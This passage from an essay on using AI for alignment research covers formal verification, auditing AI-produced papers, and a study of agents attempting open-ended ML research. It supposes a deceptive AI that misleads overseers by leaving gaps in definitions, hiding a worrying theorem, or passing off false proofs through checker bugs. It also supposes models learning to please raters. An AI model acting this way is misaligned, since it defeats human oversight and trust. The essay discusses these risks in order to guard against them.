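The evidence about modelling and specification is much thinner. Ammann hopes that AI will greatly reduce the labour needed to produce verified software, partly by inferring formal specifications from old code and its tests. That labour was the main obstacle to repeating the success of HACMS. But a specification inferred from old code describes what the code does, including its bugs. Suppose a payroll program has always paid one group of employees twice in leap years. The AI could write a specification that requires the double payment and prove that a new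 program meets it, and the error would remain unless someone who knows how the payroll is meant to work noticed it.

Human auditing is slow, and the October release suggests what happens when AI produces material much faster than people can read it. OpenAI's list of abstracts alone runs to about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut called just going through it overwhelming, as Infobae reports. At two weeks per manuscript, one expert would need almost 28 years to read them all. Many experts can work at once, but few people can judge any given paper, and even they may struggle. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop, though another mathematician thought the ones he had seen cited other people's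 work better than earlier efforts had.

A model of an electricity grid could be just as hard to audit as these papers. Ammann can reasonably reply that experts would build it in stages and read each part as they went, instead of receiving hundreds of finished documents in a day. That makes auditing more feasible, but it limits the work to the experts' pace.

### Agents attempting open-ended research

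In most alignment research, the researcher has to decide what to investigate and whether the answer is good, and Lean can't check either decision. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two machine-learning projects intended for NeurIPS, a leading conference. The projects were still unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The original researchers then judged the agents' work.

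The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and got a similar outcome.

Two projects are too few to establish a failure rate. The judges had also spent a long time on their own answers, which may have made them hard to please, and developers have released stronger models since July. But the pattern fits what happened in mathematics. AI did well on the parts of the work with a clear test of success, such as getting code to run, and badly where success depended on an expert's judgement. If this continues, AI will speed up the experiments and proofs in alignment research before it improves the choice of which ones to do.

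Training may also explain part of the difference. Developers can reward a model automatically whenever a proof checks or a program passes its tests, but they have no comparable automatic signal for a good research question. They could use human ratings, but a model trained on ratings may learn to write what the raters find convincing. That would be especially harmful in alignment, where nobody agrees on what a good answer looks like.

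### Trusting a theory that an AI wrote

Even if a powerful AI were excellent at open-ended research, people would seem to need the theory before they could trust the AI to write it, because the theory is meant to let them know when they can trust such an AI.

For proofs, this circle is easy to break, because a small program can check a proof regardless of who wrote it, as in guaranteed safe AI. An AI trying to pass off a false theorem would have to exploit a bug in the checker, add an extra assumption, or mark a step as proved when it wasn't. Lean has a keyword that marks unproved steps as proved, but people can automatically search for both that keyword and added assumptions.

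Conceptual arguments offer no such protection. Suppose an AI proposes a mathematical definition of manipulation, along with a proof that its successor will never manipulate anyone in that sense. Lean can check the proof, but not whether the definition leaves out a kind of manipulation that the AI knows about and people don't. A deceptive AI could mislead people without lying about the mathematics, either by deliberately leaving such a gap in the definition or by proving many reassuring theorems and never mentioning the one that would worry people.

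An honest mistake could do the same damage. The AI might recommend a definition that works for every system studied so far but fails for the next one.

Still, people can judge a concept for themselves even if they could not have invented it. Students who could never have devised Cantor's theory of infinite sets can follow it and see that it clears up the old confusion about infinity. If an AI explained corrigibility equally well, researchers might recognise that the explanation was right. So distrust of the AI is not enough reason to reject the idea.

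This works best with an author who is trying to be understood. A superhuman AI might be able to choose definitions that look right to people with certain blind spots, which Cantor was not doing, and it would be aiming for the readers' feeling that everything now made sense. Even in mathematics, specialists have had trouble with some of OpenAI's papers, though the model had no apparent reason to mislead them and the questions had definite answers.

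There are several ways to reduce the problem:

- People could rely on weaker AI systems that couldn't carry out a successful deception. But these may also be the ones that are least useful for conceptual work.
- They could ask for predictions about existing models and test them. That would expose many bad theories, though a theory that is right about existing models can still be wrong about a system past the critical try, which is the difficulty in premise 2.
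- They could have AI systems criticise one another's arguments, as in debate. This helps most if the systems don't share the same weaknesses and don't gain by agreeing with one another.
- They could keep the definitions for themselves and let AI do only the proofs. This is stricter than Ammann's plan, in which AI also helps experts to write the models.

Having people write the definitions is the safest of these options, but also the slowest. In the invented example of a theory that needs 30 years of work, AI proofs would save nine years, and people would still need 21 years to do the rest. They could go faster by letting AI draft the concepts too, but they would then need good reasons to trust the drafts before the theory existed to provide them.
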